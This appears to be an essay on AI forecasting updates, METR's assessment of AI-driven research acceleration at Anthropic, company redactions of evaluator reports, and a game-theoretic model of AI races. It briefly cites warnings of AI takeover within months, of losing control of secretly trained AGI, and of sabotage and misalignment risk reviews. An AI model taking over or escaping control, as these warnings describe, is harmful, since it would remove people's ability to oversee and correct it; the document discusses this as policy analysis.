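A forecaster can therefore write an honest story set in 2027 while believing that AGI will more likely arrive later. Few people who see only the title will realize this, and in November 2025 the team added a note to the site to explain it. The title invited a misunderstanding, so Yudkowsky's complaint is partly justified. Habryka's argument supports announcing a short forecast, but a title that did not look like a deadline would have served that purpose just as well.

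### Forecasting in public since then

The team kept publishing its results, including unflattering ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI Futures Project said it planned to revise its forecasts every quarter. Kokotajlo had just moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

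Because the forecaster publishes updates every three months and explains each change, observers are less likely to take a sudden change of date as a sign of a secret discovery.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI researcher better than the best humans would likely arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The estimate implied that this acceleration was five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November at under 4%.

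They published in a hurry because they thought the subject was urgent, and admitted that their modelling might contain errors. They also showed how much the date depended on the method. Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about what to research gave July or September 2027, while extending employees' reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028.

Lifland and colleagues followed part of Karnofsky's advice by putting the date for AGI next to the reasons for caution. They wrote that companies were not on track to align AGI, and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They also warned that if AGI were built soon, China could probably steal the training recipe. In context, this warning is an argument against racing, because a country gains little from reaching a dangerous technology first if its rival can copy it. An official who saw only the warning,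 however, could be alarmed into racing harder.

Paul Christiano, who had argued in 2023 for publishing more about what models can do, went further that month. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he gave three days of public talks and an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, warning that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Anthropic could learn little about its own progress from either warning, since METR had based its estimate on the company's internal data. But its competitors could now read an outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic was moving.

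## Should laboratories reveal how fast their AI is improving?

Those competitors could read METR's estimate, but not most of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in an opening notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is the old argument for silence, now made by a company that holds some of the best evidence about how near AGI is and also has commercial interests to protect.

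### What METR saw and concluded

METR began as the evaluations team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It held about 15 interviews with staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

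Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, those whose results a program or another model can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence METR could publish was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4.

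Someone who sees only the benchmarks therefore can't rule out that Anthropic sped up by as little as 10%. METR was more confident partly because of evidence it could not publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought METR was implying that the full case was stronger than the public one.

METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that it could soon do so (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

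### What METR thought of the redactions

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted information, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are. A table in the assessment lists evidence METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to withhold.

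METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a motive to keep its criticism mild. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR could disclose that the check was dropped, but it had no finding to publish because it had not yet reached a conclusion.

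Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Here too, outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. Anthropic was also then preparing to sell shares to the public.

Bottleneck analysis is the hardest case. The acceleration may fade if a shortage of chips or data soon limits what AI adds to research, but otherwise it may compound. METR could publish its conclusion that it saw no bottleneck holding progress back, but Anthropic redacted much of the supporting detail. Governments deciding how urgently to act would have good reason to want that detail, but so would a rival, because it might show which obstacles Anthropic had overcome.

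Anthropic's August risk report is an easier case. In the public version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic described a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

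In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording was literally consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to two. Writing "slightly below two, and possibly above it" would have given competitors almost no useful information, so the fear of helping them is a poor excuse for leaving it out.

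### The case against building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo made a broader case for disclosure in 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He thought there was a good chance that somebody would train AGI before the end of the decade, and expected the company to keep it secret for months while using it to automate research. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought such secrecy would increase the risk of losing control of AI and the risk that a few people would use it to gain power over everyone else.

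He had once believed that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder. By 2025 he thought they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what was happening even if the American public did not. He noted that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If he is right, secrecy works better against voters and outside scientists than against governments with spies.

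One reader asked about competition within the United States. American companies probably don't spy on each other as thoroughly as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so secrecy might still slow a domestic competitor or a developer of open models. The reader expected that publishing internal metrics and demonstrations would show competitors which research directions to pursue and help them raise money.

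More detailed metrics reveal more to competitors. If a company discloses that one new stage of training produced most of last quarter's gains, its competitors learn where to direct their computing power, but if it discloses only that its models are improving twice as fast, they still have to find out why. Kokotajlo's claim that rivals are already racing as hard as they can doesn't address the worry about research directions, because a company already spending all its money could still use the information to choose better research.

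The worry about funding applies even if a laboratory publishes only a number, since investors don't need to understand the methods. But the leading companies already attract enormous sums, and some investors may decide that nobody can catch a leader whose progress is accelerating. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore a strong one for announcing that AGI exists or that research has sped up, but a much weaker one for publishing the experiments that explain it.

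### What assessors may publish

Companies have recently given outside assessors more access, with varying rights to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. Still, the possibility of a veto may lead reviewers to write more cautiously.

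In October 2026 Anthropic announced new terms in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic could require narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

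METR used a different arrangement for an earlier report on the risk of AI agents causing harm inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each received a private report and approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

| Arrangement | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part |
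| METR's acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information |
| METR's report on four companies, 2026 | Decide which non-public evidence appears |
| Anthropic's October 2026 terms for METR | Require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November 2026 | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's promise of narrow redactions sounds stricter than OpenAI's terms, since nearly everything inside an AI company is confidential. In practice, much depends on who decides what counts as narrow. The acceleration assessment was already under way when Anthropic announced its new terms. METR was free to state its conclusions but lost most of its best evidence, and assessors at either company could end up in the same position.

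### Does knowing a rival's progress make a race more dangerous?

Competitors can learn how well a laboratory is doing even from a disclosure that reveals no technique. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the effect of this knowledge in "Racing to the Precipice", a 2013 report later published in a journal.

Each team in the model has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. The team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

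Suppose there are two teams, with μ = 2 and e = 1. The leader has a capability of 1.6 and its rival 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(1 + e). The leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.8, wins, and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

Now suppose each team also knows the other's capability. If the leader keeps its safety at 0.8, its score is 0.8, and the rival can win by choosing a safety level just under 0.4. The rival prefers a 40% chance of a safe victory to certain defeat. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.4. The rival then could not overtake it even by abandoning safety completely, but the chance of disaster rises to 60%.

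Knowing a rival's capability can also make the race safer. If the rival's capability is only 0.2, a leader that knows this can take every precaution and still win, whereas one that doesn't would run a 20% risk of disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster in both cases, and the average over all possible pairs of teams.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Rival at 1.2 | Rival at 0.2 | Average |
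|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | μ/(2e) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | c/(1 + e) | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Everyone's | (leader's c − rival's c)/e | 60% | 0% | 42% |

Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Complete ignorance is safest in these examples, but an AI company can hardly avoid knowing how good its own models are, so the realistic choice is between the last two rows. Which of those is riskier can change. If μ and e are both 0.5, the formulas give an average risk of 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's.

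The 2013 model also leaves out luck, because the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager let the winner depend partly on chance. They call a race more decisive the more a small lead in performance raises a team's probability of winning. Revealing capabilities had the same two opposing effects as in the example, calming teams that turned out to be far apart and alarming those that were close. On balance, public information was more dangerous than private information in highly decisive races and less dangerous in less decisive ones.

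The case of two equal teams shows why decisiveness matters. A team that learns its rival is level will be strongly tempted to drop a precaution if doing so raises its chance of winning from 50% to 95%. If the chance rises only to 52%, the extra risk of disaster is probably not worth it.

Nobody knows how decisive a small lead in the race to AGI would be. DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests that such a lead may not last. But if AI increasingly speeds up AI research, a company that is slightly ahead could pull away from the others. METR's evidence about bottlenecks would help outsiders judge how likely this is, and therefore whether disclosure is dangerous, but Anthropic redacted some of it.

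In both models, information only reveals who is ahead. Disclosure never makes a rival more capable, so the models omit the harm Anthropic says it wants to prevent. They also leave out voters and regulators, who might use the same information to slow everybody down, and Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled states with a military technology, not companies. When only Anthropic lets METR publish, its rivals learn about Anthropic but Anthropic learns nothing about them, and neither model's public case covers this. The models give good reason to doubt that openness always calms a race, but they don't show whether METR should have published more.

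### Options between secrecy and full disclosure

A company can publish its conclusions and withhold its methods, which is roughly what Anthropic allowed METR to do. This was enough to lead the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts within days. But readers then have to trust the evaluator. METR helped them by disclosing that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict of interest had reviewed that person's work.

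Conclusions also need clear definitions. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR thought the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both could be right, because people who write code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research asked Anthropic to explain the reasons for such an estimate, even if the company had to redact some evidence, and ideally to have a third party conduct the surveys and interviews.

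Companies could also publish test scores for their unreleased models, with the date each became available to most staff. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once but not accelerated, and that the acceleration is much easier to see when internal models are included. Rivals couldn't learn how to train a model from scores and dates, but they could learn how far behind they are, which could matter if winning the race would bring a decisive advantage.

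Another option is to publish the sensitive evidence later, as Google DeepMind reportedly does with some papers. This works for a technique that rivals will soon find for themselves, and it would eventually let readers check METR's judgement. But at twice the old pace, a six-month delay hides as much progress as Anthropic used to make in a year. The evidence may then arrive too late for a government deciding whether to intervene.

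Evaluators can also read material withheld from the public. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts so METR could compare them. METR (2026) reviewed both the redactions and the argument in a later Anthropic sabotage report. An evaluator with this access can warn readers when redactions change the overall impression a report gives, but it cannot order a company to slow down.

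Some people want governments to see the evidence METR could not publish. Mowshowitz supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and science committee, asked for the unredacted report in November 2026. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the refusal made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

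Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His distinction is sound, because a report that stays with the committee cannot speed up a rival. Anthropic would need to show that the committee was likely to leak the report, or that officials who read it would join the race themselves, and White's letter contained neither argument.

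Confidential access would not fully satisfy Kokotajlo, since a small group would still make the decisions and the public could not check them. It would at least add people who don't work for the company. If Anthropic worries about copies leaking, it could let the committee's members and a technical adviser read the redacted passages at its London office without taking anything away.
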